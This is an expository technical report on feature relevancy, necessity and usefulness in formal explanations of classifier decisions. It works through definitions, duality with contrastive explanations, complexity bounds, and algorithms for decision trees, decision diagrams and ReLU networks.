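# Feature relevancy and feature necessity in formal explanations of classifier decisions

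## What it means for a feature to be relevant or necessary

A classifier is a function that maps the values of a list of features, such as a loan applicant's salary and age, to a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". Formal explainability is a branch of explainable AI that uses mathematical analysis of this function to produce explanations that come with a proof. The basic explanation is a set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the decision, but would no longer be enough if any feature were removed from the set. A decision often has several such sets. A feature is *relevant* to the decision if it is in at least one of them, and *necessary* if it is in all of them.

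The terms "relevant" and "necessary" come from logic-based abduction, which infers hypotheses that would explain an observation. Researchers in that field have studied both notions since the early 1990s. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) connected them to machine-learned classifiers. One practical reason to study them is that an auditor may want to know whether a protected feature, such as gender, appears in any explanation of a refused loan. This is much harder to determine for some kinds of classifier than for others.

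### A classifier with four features

Huang and colleagues work with a small example. Four features, x1 to x4, each take the value 0 or 1. The classifier predicts 1 if at least one of the following conditions holds, and 0 otherwise:

- x1 = 1 and x2 = 1
- x1 = 1 and x4 = 1
- x3 = 1 and x4 = 1

The input (0, 1, 0, 0) meets none of them, so the prediction is 0. A set of features is sufficient for this prediction if fixing them at their values in this input keeps all three conditions unmet, whatever values the other features take. Since x2 is 1, the first condition is guaranteed to stay unmet only if x1 is fixed at 0, so every sufficient set contains feature 1. Fixing x1 at 0 also keeps the second condition unmet. Fixing either x3 or x4 at 0 keeps the third unmet. The minimal sufficient explanations are therefore {1, 3} and {1, 4}.

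Feature 1 is in both explanations, so it is necessary. Features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary. Feature 2 is in neither explanation, so it is irrelevant.

Feature 2 is irrelevant only for this decision. If x1 is flipped, the input becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and the classifier predicts 1 through the first condition alone. The only minimal sufficient explanation is then {1, 2}, so feature 2 is necessary. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) defines a global property, calling a feature *useful* if changing its value changes the prediction for at least one possible input. All four features here are useful.

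### Definitions

Let F = {1, …, m} be the set of features and κ the classifier. An instance (v, c) is an input v = (v1, …, vm) together with its class c = κ(v). For a given instance:

- A set S of features is *sufficient* if κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all features in S.
- S is a *minimal sufficient explanation* if S is sufficient and no proper subset of S is.
- A set Y of features is a *contrastive explanation* if some input x that agrees with v on all features outside Y has κ(x) ≠ c, and no proper subset of Y has this property.
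- A target feature t is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation and *irrelevant* otherwise. It is *necessary* if it belongs to every one.

The full feature set F is always sufficient, because v is the only point that agrees with v on every feature. Removing features from F until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency leaves a minimal sufficient explanation, so every instance has at least one. A necessary feature appears in all of an instance's minimal sufficient explanations, so it appears in at least one and is therefore relevant.

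Terminology varies across the literature. Minimal sufficient explanations are also called "abductive explanations", "prime-implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons". Capdevielle and Cifuentes reserve "sufficient reason" for minimal sets, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) report in *ExplAIner* that other authors use it for any sufficient set. Arenas and colleagues also write a contrastive explanation as its complement, the largest part of the input that can stay fixed while the prediction changes. Where the definition above gives the set {1}, they would write (⊥, 1, 0, 0), with ⊥ marking the first feature as blank.

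### Dropping one feature at a time

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Suppose S is sufficient and S′ contains S. Any input that agrees with v on S′ also agrees with v on S, so it has class c. This property is called *monotonicity*, and most of what follows depends on it.

The first use of monotonicity is in testing whether a sufficient set S is minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets is sufficient. It is enough to check the sets formed by removing one feature from S. Suppose some proper subset Z of S is sufficient, and let j be a feature of S that is not in Z. Then Z is a subset of S \ {j}, the set S without j, so by monotonicity S \ {j} is sufficient too. For a set of 20 features, this takes 20 checks instead of 1,048,575, the number of proper subsets.

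The same reasoning gives a way to find one explanation. The procedure starts with all the features, goes through them in some order, and deletes each one whose removal leaves a sufficient set. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, prove that the result is minimal even though the procedure tries each feature only once. If a feature i could be removed from the final set, monotonicity implies that it could also have been removed from the larger set in which it was tried, so the procedure would already have deleted it. The procedure takes m sufficiency checks, each of which tests whether a given set of features is sufficient.

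In the running example, testing the features for removal in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {1, 4}. Feature 1 has to stay because the first condition can come true when x1 is free. Features 2 and 3 can be removed, but feature 4 then has to stay because {1} alone does not rule out the third condition. The order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives {1, 3}.

### Why one explanation does not settle relevancy

An auditor who asked about feature 3 and ran the first order would get {1, 4} and might wrongly conclude that feature 3 played no part. Huang and colleagues point out more generally that the target feature t may not appear in the explanation that the algorithm happens to compute. If a single explanation contains t, then t is relevant, but it may or may not be necessary. If the explanation lacks t, then t is not necessary, though it could still be relevant.

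Trying t last works for feature 3 above, but in general the procedure can still delete a relevant feature that it tries last. Take a classifier that predicts 1 when (t and a) or (b and c) holds, and an input where all four features equal 1. The minimal sufficient explanations are {t, a} and {b, c}, so t is relevant. In the order a, b, c, t, the procedure first deletes a, because b and c still guarantee the prediction. It then has to keep b and c, and finally it deletes t because b and c are sufficient without it.

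Any order that starts with b and c leads to {t, a}. More generally, every minimal sufficient explanation results from some order, because the features outside it can all be removed if they are tried first. So t is relevant exactly when some order leads to an explanation that contains t, and m features have m! orders.

Listing all the explanations is no safer, because there can be too many. Cooper and Marques-Silva describe a bank that lends to a couple if at least one partner earns enough and at least one is young enough. If both partners pass both tests, the decision has four minimal sufficient explanations, each pairing one salary with one age. All four features are relevant and none is necessary. With twenty such requirements, each of which either of two features can meet, an input in which all forty features pass has 2^20 explanations, more than a million. Capdevielle and Cifuentes note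 that the number of explanations can be exponential in the size of the model.

### Duality with contrastive explanations

Contrastive explanations are another way to describe the same structure. The running instance has exactly two, {1} and {3, 4}. Freeing feature 1 alone is enough to change the prediction, because the first condition holds when x1 is 1. If feature 1 stays at 0, only the third condition can become true, and that requires changing both x3 and x4.

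A set *hits* a family of sets if it shares at least one element with each of them. The duality theorem in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) is that the minimal sufficient explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Here the contrastive explanations are {1} and {3, 4}. A set that hits both must contain 1 and either 3 or 4, so the minimal ones are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, as before. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {1, 3} and {1, 4} are {1} and {3, 4}.

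Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Reiter's work in the 1980s on model-based diagnosis, the problem of finding which components of a system are at fault. There is also a short direct argument. A set S of features is insufficient exactly when freeing the features outside S can change the prediction. This happens exactly when some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. So S is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. The reverse direction follows by the same argument with the roles swapped.

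A feature t belongs to every minimal hitting set exactly when {t} is one of the sets to hit. A feature is therefore necessary exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction.

The second, which appears in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), is that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. Suppose t belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation S, which is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations. Some contrastive explanation must contain t and no other feature of S, since otherwise S could drop t and still hit them all. The converse follows by duality. Relevancy is therefore the same whether it is defined by sufficient or contrastive explanations. In the stretched loan example, the forty features have over a million minimal sufficient explanations but only twenty contrastive ones, a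 pair for each requirement. Those twenty pairs together cover all forty features, so every feature is relevant. Other classifiers have far more contrastive explanations than minimal sufficient ones, so listing the contrastive explanations is not a general solution either.

*Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a lecture course, gives a scoring example. Five features with values 0 or 1 have the weights 10, 5, 5, 2 and 1, and the classifier predicts 1 if the weighted sum is at least 15. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the minimal contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is necessary. If the threshold is lowered to 10, the sufficient and contrastive explanations swap, so the minimal sufficient explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, and no feature is necessary.

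Features 4 and 5 have positive weights but are irrelevant at both thresholds, so a positive weight doesn't show that a feature matters. No combination of the other features' weights comes close enough to either threshold for the weights of features 4 and 5, which are 2 and 1, to change the outcome. Neither feature is useful, and the classifier would make the same predictions on all inputs without them.

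### Witness sets

Huang and colleagues show that a feature t is relevant if it has a *witness set*, which is a set W containing t such that W is sufficient and W \ {t} is not. W need not be a minimal sufficient explanation, so this is a weaker requirement than exhibiting one that contains t.

*Lemma.* If W is a witness set for t, then every minimal sufficient explanation inside W contains t. A feature is relevant exactly when it has a witness set.

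*Proof.* Let Z be a minimal sufficient explanation inside W. If Z lacked t, it would lie inside W \ {t}, and by monotonicity W \ {t} would be sufficient, which it is not. So Z contains t. At least one such Z exists, because the deletion procedure can start from W instead of F, and so t is relevant. Conversely, if t is relevant, a minimal sufficient explanation that contains t is itself a witness set, since by minimality it stops being sufficient without t. ∎

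In the running example, {1, 2, 3} is a witness set for feature 3. It is sufficient, but {1, 2} is not, since x3 and x4 could both change to 1. {1, 2, 3} is not minimal, because it stays sufficient without feature 2, but the lemma does not require minimality. Feature 2 has no witness set, because every sufficient set that contains it ({1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}) stays sufficient when feature 2 is removed. The full set F is a witness set for feature 1, so by the lemma every minimal sufficient explanation contains feature 1, which makes feature 1 necessary.

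Confirming a witness set takes fewer sufficiency checks than confirming a minimal sufficient explanation. For a set of 400 features, the witness set takes two checks, while the minimal sufficient explanation takes 401, one for the whole set and one for each feature to see whether it is superfluous.

### How hard the question can get

Complexity theory sorts yes/no questions by the resources needed to answer them. The class P contains those that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Larger classes cover questions with a search hidden in them, and for a classifier that is quick to run they look like this:

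- *Does some input get class 1?* A single input of class 1 proves the answer "yes", and one run of the classifier confirms it. Questions of the form "does some choice work?", with a fast check for any proposed choice, make up NP.
- *Does every input get class 1?* Here a single input proves the answer "no". Questions of the form "does every choice work?" make up coNP.
- *Can the first half of the features take values that force class 1, whatever the other half do?* Even someone who held the right values would have to defend them against every reply. Questions of the form "does some choice work against every reply?" make up Σ2P, which belongs to the second level of a ladder of classes that complexity theorists know as the polynomial hierarchy.

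Σ2P contains both NP and coNP. Most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger than either, but this is unproven. A SAT solver, which decides whether a propositional formula has a satisfying assignment, can settle an NP question in a single call. That call may be slow in the worst case, but it is fast on many formulas of practical interest. A Σ2P question seems to need more than one call unless the formula becomes enormous, so algorithms usually alternate between proposing a choice and searching for a counterexample to it.

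Checking sufficiency means checking whether every input that agrees with v on S has class c. Cooper and Marques-Silva point out that this check is in coNP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because one such input with a different class refutes sufficiency. For some kinds of classifier, the check is in P. The complexity of the check gives a general upper bound on the complexity of deciding relevancy.

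If the sufficiency check runs in polynomial time, relevancy is in NP, because one can guess a set W that contains t and confirm with two polynomial-time checks that W is a witness set. Huang and colleagues prove this bound by guessing a minimal sufficient explanation and testing each of its features in turn, which is slower but still polynomial. Arenas and colleagues draw on database theory to define a query language that can express both relevancy and necessity. They show that, under the same assumption, a fixed number of SAT calls answers any fixed query in the language, however large the model.

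Now suppose only that checking sufficiency is in coNP. We again choose a set W that contains t, along with an input y that agrees with v on W \ {t} but has a class other than c. Running the classifier once on y confirms that W \ {t} is not sufficient. We must still check that W is sufficient, meaning that every input that agrees with v on W has class c. Relevancy is therefore in Σ2P, because it requires that some W and y exist for which a condition holds on all such inputs.

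Huang and colleagues state the condition for this second bound as a sufficiency check "in NP", which is imprecise. They apply the bound to decision lists, rule sets, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, where the check is whether every input with the same values for the chosen features gets the same prediction. That check belongs in coNP. The bound still holds because a Σ2P procedure can use a SAT solver, which can determine both whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is unsatisfiable.

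These are upper bounds, and the actual complexity for a particular kind of classifier may be much lower. Decision trees have a polynomial-time sufficiency check, which puts relevancy in NP, but for them relevancy is actually in P. For DNF classifiers, which are rule sets that predict 1 when at least one conjunction of conditions holds, the bound is tight because relevancy is as hard as any problem in Σ2P.

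## Necessity in any classifier

A feature t is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing t, with every other feature fixed, can change the prediction. If t has two values, checking this takes one extra run of the classifier, whether the classifier is a small decision tree or a large neural network. Deciding relevancy, by contrast, can require searching through exponentially many candidate witness sets.

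### The one-feature test

The duality with contrastive explanations already implies this fact. A direct proof uses only monotonicity, and it also shows what the test costs.

*Theorem.* Let v be an input with class c, and let t be a feature. The following statements are equivalent:

1. t is necessary.
2. F \ {t} is not sufficient.
3. Some input that differs from v only in t has a class other than c.

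*Proof.* If F \ {t} is sufficient, the deletion procedure can start from it and will end at a minimal sufficient explanation without t, so t is not necessary. Conversely, if t is not necessary, some minimal sufficient explanation Z lacks t. Z lies inside F \ {t}, so F \ {t} is sufficient by monotonicity. This proves that statements 1 and 2 are equivalent. The inputs that agree with v on F \ {t} are v itself and the inputs that differ from v only in t, so F \ {t} fails to be sufficient exactly when one of these has a class other than c. ∎

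Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 that statements 1 and 2 are equivalent, so we can decide whether feature t is necessary with a single check of whether all the other features are sufficient. Deciding necessity therefore takes polynomial time whenever checking sufficiency does, as it does for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotone classifiers and several kinds of compiled circuit. For neural networks, a general sufficiency check is coNP-complete, so this argument alone shows only that deciding necessity is in NP.

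That bound is too pessimistic, because the check on F \ {t} is unusually easy. Sufficiency checks are hard when many features are free, since exponentially many inputs could refute sufficiency. Here only t is free, so there are only as many inputs to try as t has values. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) used this to show that necessity can be tested in polynomial time for neural networks with binary features. Capdevielle and Cifuentes state the result for features with any finite set of values, where the test takes at most one run of the classifier per value of t.

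On the running example, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) with prediction 0, the test consists of four runs:

| Feature changed | New input | Prediction | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | no |

Changing one feature at a time cannot distinguish features 3 and 4, which are relevant, from feature 2, which is not.

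The test needs only the classifier's outputs. For an input with 1,000 binary features, 1,001 runs, including one on the input itself, find every necessary feature. The test assumes that every value of t can occur together with the rest of v, which is not true of all data.

### Faster algorithms for trees and decision diagrams

A numerical feature has too many values to try one by one, but often most are interchangeable. If a tree compares age only with 30 and 50, it treats all ages up to 30 alike, all ages above 30 and up to 50 alike, and all ages above 50 alike, so three runs with one age from each range are enough. Capdevielle and Cifuentes note that this works for any model that uses its numerical features only in such comparisons, including forests and boosted trees.

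Running a tree from the root for every feature and every range repeats a lot of work. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an algorithm that finds all the necessary features of a decision tree in time proportional to the number of features plus the number of nodes:

1. Follow v from the root to its leaf. If no node on this path tests a feature, that feature is not necessary, because changing it leaves the path as it was.
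2. At each node on the path, take the feature t that the node tests and explore the branch that v did not enter. At nodes in this branch that test other features, go where v would go. At nodes that test t again, explore every side that some remaining value of t can reach.
3. If any of these walks ends at a leaf with a class other than c, then t is necessary. If none does, at any node on the path that tests t, then t is not necessary.

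Each unexplored branch is attached to exactly one node on the path, so the algorithm enters it once, for one feature. The algorithm visits each node at most once, so the total time is linear.

The published criterion for trees is reversed. It counts a feature as necessary when all its values lead to the class of v, but by the theorem this is the condition for the feature *not* to be necessary. Swapping the two answers corrects the algorithm.

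One tree for the running example tests x1 at the root. If x1 = 0, it tests x3 and predicts 0 if x3 = 0, or the value of x4 if x3 = 1. If x1 = 1, it tests x2 and predicts 1 if x2 = 1, or the value of x4 if x2 = 0. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) reaches a leaf with class 0 after the tests of x1 and x3. Features 2 and 4 are not on this path, so they are not necessary. Feature 1 is necessary because changing x1 to 1 changes the prediction to 1, since x2 = 1. Feature 3 is not necessary, since x4 = 0 and the prediction therefore stays 0 when x3 changes to 1.

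A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) resembles a tree, except that several branches may lead into the same node. "Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice. In the tree above, the two tests of x4 can become a single shared node. The unexplored branches of an FBDD can share nodes, so traversing each one separately could visit the same nodes many times. The algorithm for FBDDs therefore works up from the leaves, recording for each node the class that v would get if it started there.

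If a node on the path of v tests t, no node below it tests t again, so the classes recorded for its two children are the predictions for v with t = 0 and with t = 1. By the theorem, t is necessary exactly when these predictions differ. The published criterion again has the sign reversed and requires them to be equal. In the example, the children of the x1 node have classes 0 and 1, so feature 1 is necessary. Both children of the x3 node have class 0, so feature 3 is not necessary.

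This shortcut fails for diagrams that test a feature repeatedly, because the class recorded below a node may then depend on the old value of t. The one-feature test still works for these diagrams, but it needs a full run for each value.

### Continuous inputs

The one-feature test is only practical if t has few cases to try. Many neural networks take real numbers as inputs and have no short list of thresholds to try. Their usual building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Fixing every feature except t turns a ReLU network into a function of t whose graph consists of straight pieces. The feature t is necessary if this function crosses the decision threshold anywhere in the range of t.

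If the network is shallow, one can go through all the pieces. Each unit adds at most one new breakpoint within each piece it receives, so a network with L layers of w units has at most (w + 1)^L pieces. This bound is polynomial in w for a fixed number of layers, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the question becomes hard for deep networks.

Hardness results for ReLU networks usually need many inputs. For example, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that deciding whether a network can reach a given output is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but the number of inputs grows with the size of the logical formula that the network encodes. Testing whether a feature is necessary leaves only that one input free. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with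 a single input between 0 and 1, even if each layer has only four units.

The construction encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of x, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". For example, 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 means that y1 and y2 are both true, and 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16 means that y1 is true and y2 is false. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the codes, which are needed because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot jump from one digit to the next at a single point.

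The layers process the digits one after another and check the clauses of the formula, and the output is 0 exactly when every clause holds. For the formula (y1 or not y2) and (not y1 or y2), the input 5/16 gives output 0 and the input 7/16 gives output 3/4. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so Bournez and colleagues add a subnetwork whose output is 0 only very close to a valid code. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because the function either never decreases or never increases. The cases of two and three units per layer are open.

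Bournez and colleagues study how to verify networks, not how to explain them, but their result implies that testing necessity is hard. Given the network for a formula, we can define a classifier that predicts 1 if the network's output is 0, and 0 otherwise. (An extra layer that computes minus the absolute value of the output turns this into an ordinary threshold.) We then run the classifier on any x. If it predicts 1, the formula is satisfiable. If it predicts 0, its only feature is necessary exactly when some other x gets class 1, which again means the formula is satisfiable. A fast necessity test for continuous features in deep ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

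Storing x as a 32-bit floating-point number makes its domain finite, but leaves about a billion values between 0 and 1.

### A strong condition

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their theorem "bittersweet" because it makes necessity easy to compute but also shows how strict a condition it is. They suggest that necessity may not be the best basis for an explanation.

Suppose a classifier predicts 1 if x1 = 1 or x2 = 1, and take the input (1, 1). The prediction depends only on these two features, but neither is necessary, because changing either one alone leaves the prediction at 1. More generally, an input has no necessary features if no change to a single feature alters the prediction. This is probably true of most photographs, since changing one pixel rarely changes the predicted class.

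At the other extreme is a classifier that predicts 1 when an odd number of its binary features equal 1. Changing any feature changes the prediction, so every feature is necessary for every input, and the only minimal sufficient explanation is the full set F. Bassan and colleagues call a feature "globally necessary" if it is necessary for every input. They show that recognising such features takes polynomial time for FBDDs and for perceptrons, which predict 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. For neural networks with hidden layers, recognising them is coNP-complete, although checking whether a feature is necessary for one input still takes polynomial time.

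### Features that matter somewhere

Checking necessity for a single input can miss features that matter, but considering all inputs together solves this problem. A feature is useful if changing its value changes the prediction for at least one possible input.

*Theorem.* For any classifier and any feature t, the following statements are equivalent:

1. t is useful.
2. t is necessary for at least one input.
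3. t is relevant for at least one input.

*Proof.* Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent by the one-feature test. Statement 2 implies statement 3 because a necessary feature is relevant. For the remaining step, suppose t is relevant for an input v with class c, and let S be a minimal sufficient explanation that contains t. By minimality, S \ {t} is not sufficient, so some input y agrees with v on S \ {t} but has a class other than c. Change the value of t in y to its value in v. The resulting input agrees with v on all of S, so it has class c. The two inputs differ only in t and have different classes, so t is useful. ∎

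The input for which t is necessary usually differs from the one for which it is relevant. In the running example, feature 3 is relevant for (0, 1, 0, 0) through the explanation {1, 3}. If only feature 1 is fixed, the input can be (0, 1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Setting x3 back to 0 gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which has class 0. Feature 3 is therefore necessary for both of these inputs, though not for the original one.

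An auditor can use the theorem to identify irrelevant features, because a feature that is not useful is irrelevant to every decision the classifier could make. The theorem doesn't establish that a useful feature is relevant to the decision at hand, and in the running example feature 2 is useful but irrelevant.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes state the theorem in this form, and Bassan and colleagues had proved that every feature is either necessary for some input or irrelevant for all of them. They also show that the useful features form the only minimal set that fixes the prediction for every input at once, meaning that any two inputs that agree on the set have the same class. If two inputs agree on all useful features, changing the remaining features one at a time turns one input into the other, and no step changes the class. Conversely, a set that lacks a useful feature t cannot fix every prediction,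 because some pair of inputs with different classes differs only in t.

A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient explanations, but a classifier has only one minimal set of features that is sufficient for every input. The deletion procedure finds this set regardless of the order in which it tries the features.

### How hard it is to find useful features

An input and a new value for t are enough to prove that t is useful, because running the classifier twice confirms that the prediction changes. Usefulness is therefore in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, and deciding whether t is *not* useful is in coNP. For DNF classifiers, the argument in Capdevielle and Cifuentes shows that usefulness is NP-complete and its negation coNP-complete, although they swap the labels and call usefulness coNP-complete.

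Deciding whether a feature is useful to a DNF classifier is NP-hard. Given any DNF formula φ and a new feature t, let the classifier predict 1 exactly when φ is true or t = 1. If φ is true for every input, the classifier always predicts 1, so t is not useful. If φ is false for some input, t decides the prediction there, so t is useful. The hardness follows because deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete. Under the usual assumptions, deciding usefulness is still easier than deciding relevancy for one given input of a DNF classifier, which is Σ2P-hard.

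Bassan and colleagues prove that, even for a single perceptron, deciding whether a feature is irrelevant for all inputs is coNP-complete. In the earlier scoring example with threshold 15, the feature with weight 2 is useful exactly when some of the other weights add up to 13 or 14. With many large weights, checking this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of all reachable sums is enough to check this quickly.

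Usefulness is closely tied to *equivalence*, the question of whether two classifiers give the same prediction for every input. Fixing a feature t at each of its values gives a set of smaller classifiers, and t is useful exactly when they are not all equivalent. Conversely, two classifiers M1 and M2 are equivalent exactly when a new feature t is not useful in the classifier that runs M1 if t = 1 and M2 if t = 0. Capdevielle and Cifuentes conclude that usefulness can be decided in polynomial time for decision trees and for ordered decision diagrams, in which every path tests the features in the same order. They list the complexity as unknown for free diagrams and d-DNNF circuits. A d-DNNF circuit consists of "and" and "or" gates, where the inputs of an "and" gate share no features and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together.

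Randomisation gives an efficient test for both. Blum, Chandra and Wegman devised it for free diagrams, and Darwiche and Huang extended it to d-DNNF circuits. It works as follows:

1. Turn each classifier into a polynomial. A diagram node that tests x becomes x · (polynomial of the 1-branch) + (1 − x) · (polynomial of the 0-branch). In a circuit, "and" becomes multiplication, "or" becomes addition and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
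2. Choose a large prime number and give each feature a random value below it.
3. Evaluate both polynomials at these values, keeping only remainders modulo the prime. There is no need to write the polynomials out, since one pass through the nodes computes each value.
4. If the results differ, the classifiers are not equivalent. If they agree, the classifiers are equivalent with high probability.

The test works because no feature appears in these polynomials with a power above 1. Such a polynomial is determined by its values at the points where every feature is 0 or 1, and there it equals the classifier's prediction, so equivalent classifiers have identical polynomials. Classifiers that differ have different polynomials, and two different polynomials of this kind in m features agree at a random point with probability at most m divided by the prime. For 100 features and a prime near a billion,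 that bound is about one in ten million.

In the running example, fixing x3 at 0 gives the polynomial x1(x2 + (1 − x2)x4), and fixing it at 1 adds the term (1 − x1)x4. At x1 = 3, x2 = 5 and x4 = 2, the two polynomials equal −9 and −13. Because these values differ, feature 3 is useful.

Bassan and colleagues report a stronger result, a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for FBDDs. Their outline of a closely related algorithm compares pairs of leaves. This comparison is sound for trees, where only one path leads to each leaf, but in an FBDD exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf. A deterministic polynomial-time test for usefulness would also decide whether two FBDDs are equivalent, which Capdevielle and Cifuentes list as an open problem. The result seems safe for trees but doubtful for FBDDs in general.

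### Counting the inputs

Most features that a model has learned to use will be useful, so a yes/no answer does not rank them. Capdevielle and Cifuentes therefore score each feature by the number of possible inputs for which it is necessary. For binary features, dividing feature t's score by the number of inputs gives the probability that flipping t changes the prediction for a random input. This probability is called the *influence* of t in the mathematics of Boolean functions. In the running example, features 1 and 4 are each necessary for 8 of the 16 inputs, and features 2 and 3 for 4 each. Feature 4 ties for the highest score although it is not necessary for the input (0, 1, 0, 0).

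To compute the score, one counts the inputs for which t is *not* necessary. These are the inputs for which every value of t gives class 1, plus those for which every value gives class 0. For a decision tree with binary features, both counts take time at most quadratic in the size of the tree.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes tested the score on three public datasets: house prices in California, demand for rental bikes, and whether an adult's income is high. The score requires each feature to have finitely many values, so they cut the numerical features into 3, 4, 5 or 6 bins of equal width. For each dataset and number of bins, they trained 20 decision trees and averaged the scores. The trees' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 85%.

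Capdevielle and Cifuentes then compared the rankings with what earlier analyses of the datasets, many by users of the data-science site Kaggle, had found important. The top feature usually matched: median income for house prices, the hour of the day for bikes and capital gains for income. With three bins, average occupancy unexpectedly came second for house prices. They attribute this to the bins for latitude and longitude being too coarse to identify wealthy neighbourhoods.

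They also compared the score with SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the features according to their estimated contributions. The table shows how many features the two rankings had in common among their top 1, 3, 5 and 7, on average over 20 trees with 6 bins:

| Features compared | California housing | Bike sharing | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.85 |
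| Top 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Top 7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.25 |

The rankings are similar, though the bottom row overstates the similarity for housing. That dataset has only eight features, so any two rankings share at least six of their top seven. For income, SHAP always ranked the person's relationship status first, while the score ranked capital gains first.

Agreement with SHAP or with Kaggle reports is limited evidence that the score measures what a model uses, since the reports describe the data, not these trees. The score also has two built-in biases. It gives equal weight to all combinations of values, including ones that no house or person has, and it favours features with many values, because a feature with six bins has five other values that could change a prediction, while a yes/no feature has only one. A score of zero is more reliable than the ranking, since it proves that the feature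 is not useful.

### Necessary conditions for a class

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, use "necessary" differently. Their global necessary reasons are conditions that every input of a given class meets. A condition is a list of equalities and inequalities that can compare features with fixed values or with each other. If every applicant who gets a loan is male, then "the applicant is male" is a global necessary reason for the class "grant", and it exposes a bias in the model.

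When a condition of this kind fixes the value of a single feature, that feature is also necessary, in this report's sense, for every input in the class. Changing the feature breaks the condition, so the input is no longer in the class. In the loan example, gender is necessary for every granted loan.

The converse is false. In the classifier that checks whether the number of 1s is odd, every feature is necessary for every input, but with three or more features, the only global necessary reasons for either class are conditions that are always true. The running example also has only global necessary reasons that are always true, although each of its features is necessary for some input.

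Calautti and colleagues look for the most informative conditions, those that the fewest inputs satisfy. Their results imply that combining all the individual equalities and inequalities that hold throughout the class gives such a condition. Checking whether a condition holds throughout a class takes polynomial time for perceptrons and free decision diagrams, but is coNP-complete for neural networks.

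## Relevance in decision trees

For decision trees, deciding whether a feature is relevant takes only polynomial time. A feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. The prediction changes only if the input moves to a leaf with another class, and each such leaf accounts for at most one contrastive explanation. An algorithm can therefore check them all, even when there are millions of minimal sufficient explanations.

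### Collecting the path sets

For an input v with class c and a path from the root to a leaf with a different class, the *path set* consists of the features on which v fails at least one test along the path. Changing only these features of v is enough to reach the leaf.

In the tree for the running example, which tests x1 first, three paths lead to class 1. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) has class 0:

| Path to class 1 | Path set for (0, 1, 0, 0) |
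|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | {1} |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x4 = 1 | {1, 2, 4} |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | {3, 4} |

The set {1, 2, 4} contains {1}, so it is not a minimal way to change the prediction, and we drop it. The remaining sets, {1} and {3, 4}, are the two contrastive explanations from the first section, so features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant. If we kept {1, 2, 4}, feature 2 would wrongly count as relevant.

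The general algorithm is:

1. Run the tree on v to find its class c.
2. For every leaf with a class other than c, write down the path set.
3. Delete every path set that strictly contains another one.
4. Report the features in the remaining sets as relevant. Those that form a set on their own are also necessary.

This works for any number of classes and for numerical features that the tree compares with thresholds. When a path tests a feature such as age several times, the feature belongs to the path set if v fails any of those tests.

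Step 2 has to skip paths that no input can follow. Suppose a path requires age above 50 and later age at most 30, and tests no other feature. Every input fails at least one of these tests, so the path set is {age}, and including it would wrongly make age appear necessary. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) points out that such paths occur in published trees.

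### Proof that the algorithm is correct

*Lemma.* A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every path set.

*Proof.* Suppose S shares no feature with the path set D of some path. Pick an input y that follows this path, and give v the values of y on the features in D. The new input passes every test on the path, because y passes the tests on features in D and v passes the others. It reaches a leaf with another class and still agrees with v on S, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input x agrees with v on S but has another class. Wherever v fails a test on the path of x, the two inputs have different values, so the tested feature lies outside S. The path set of this path therefore shares no feature with S. ∎

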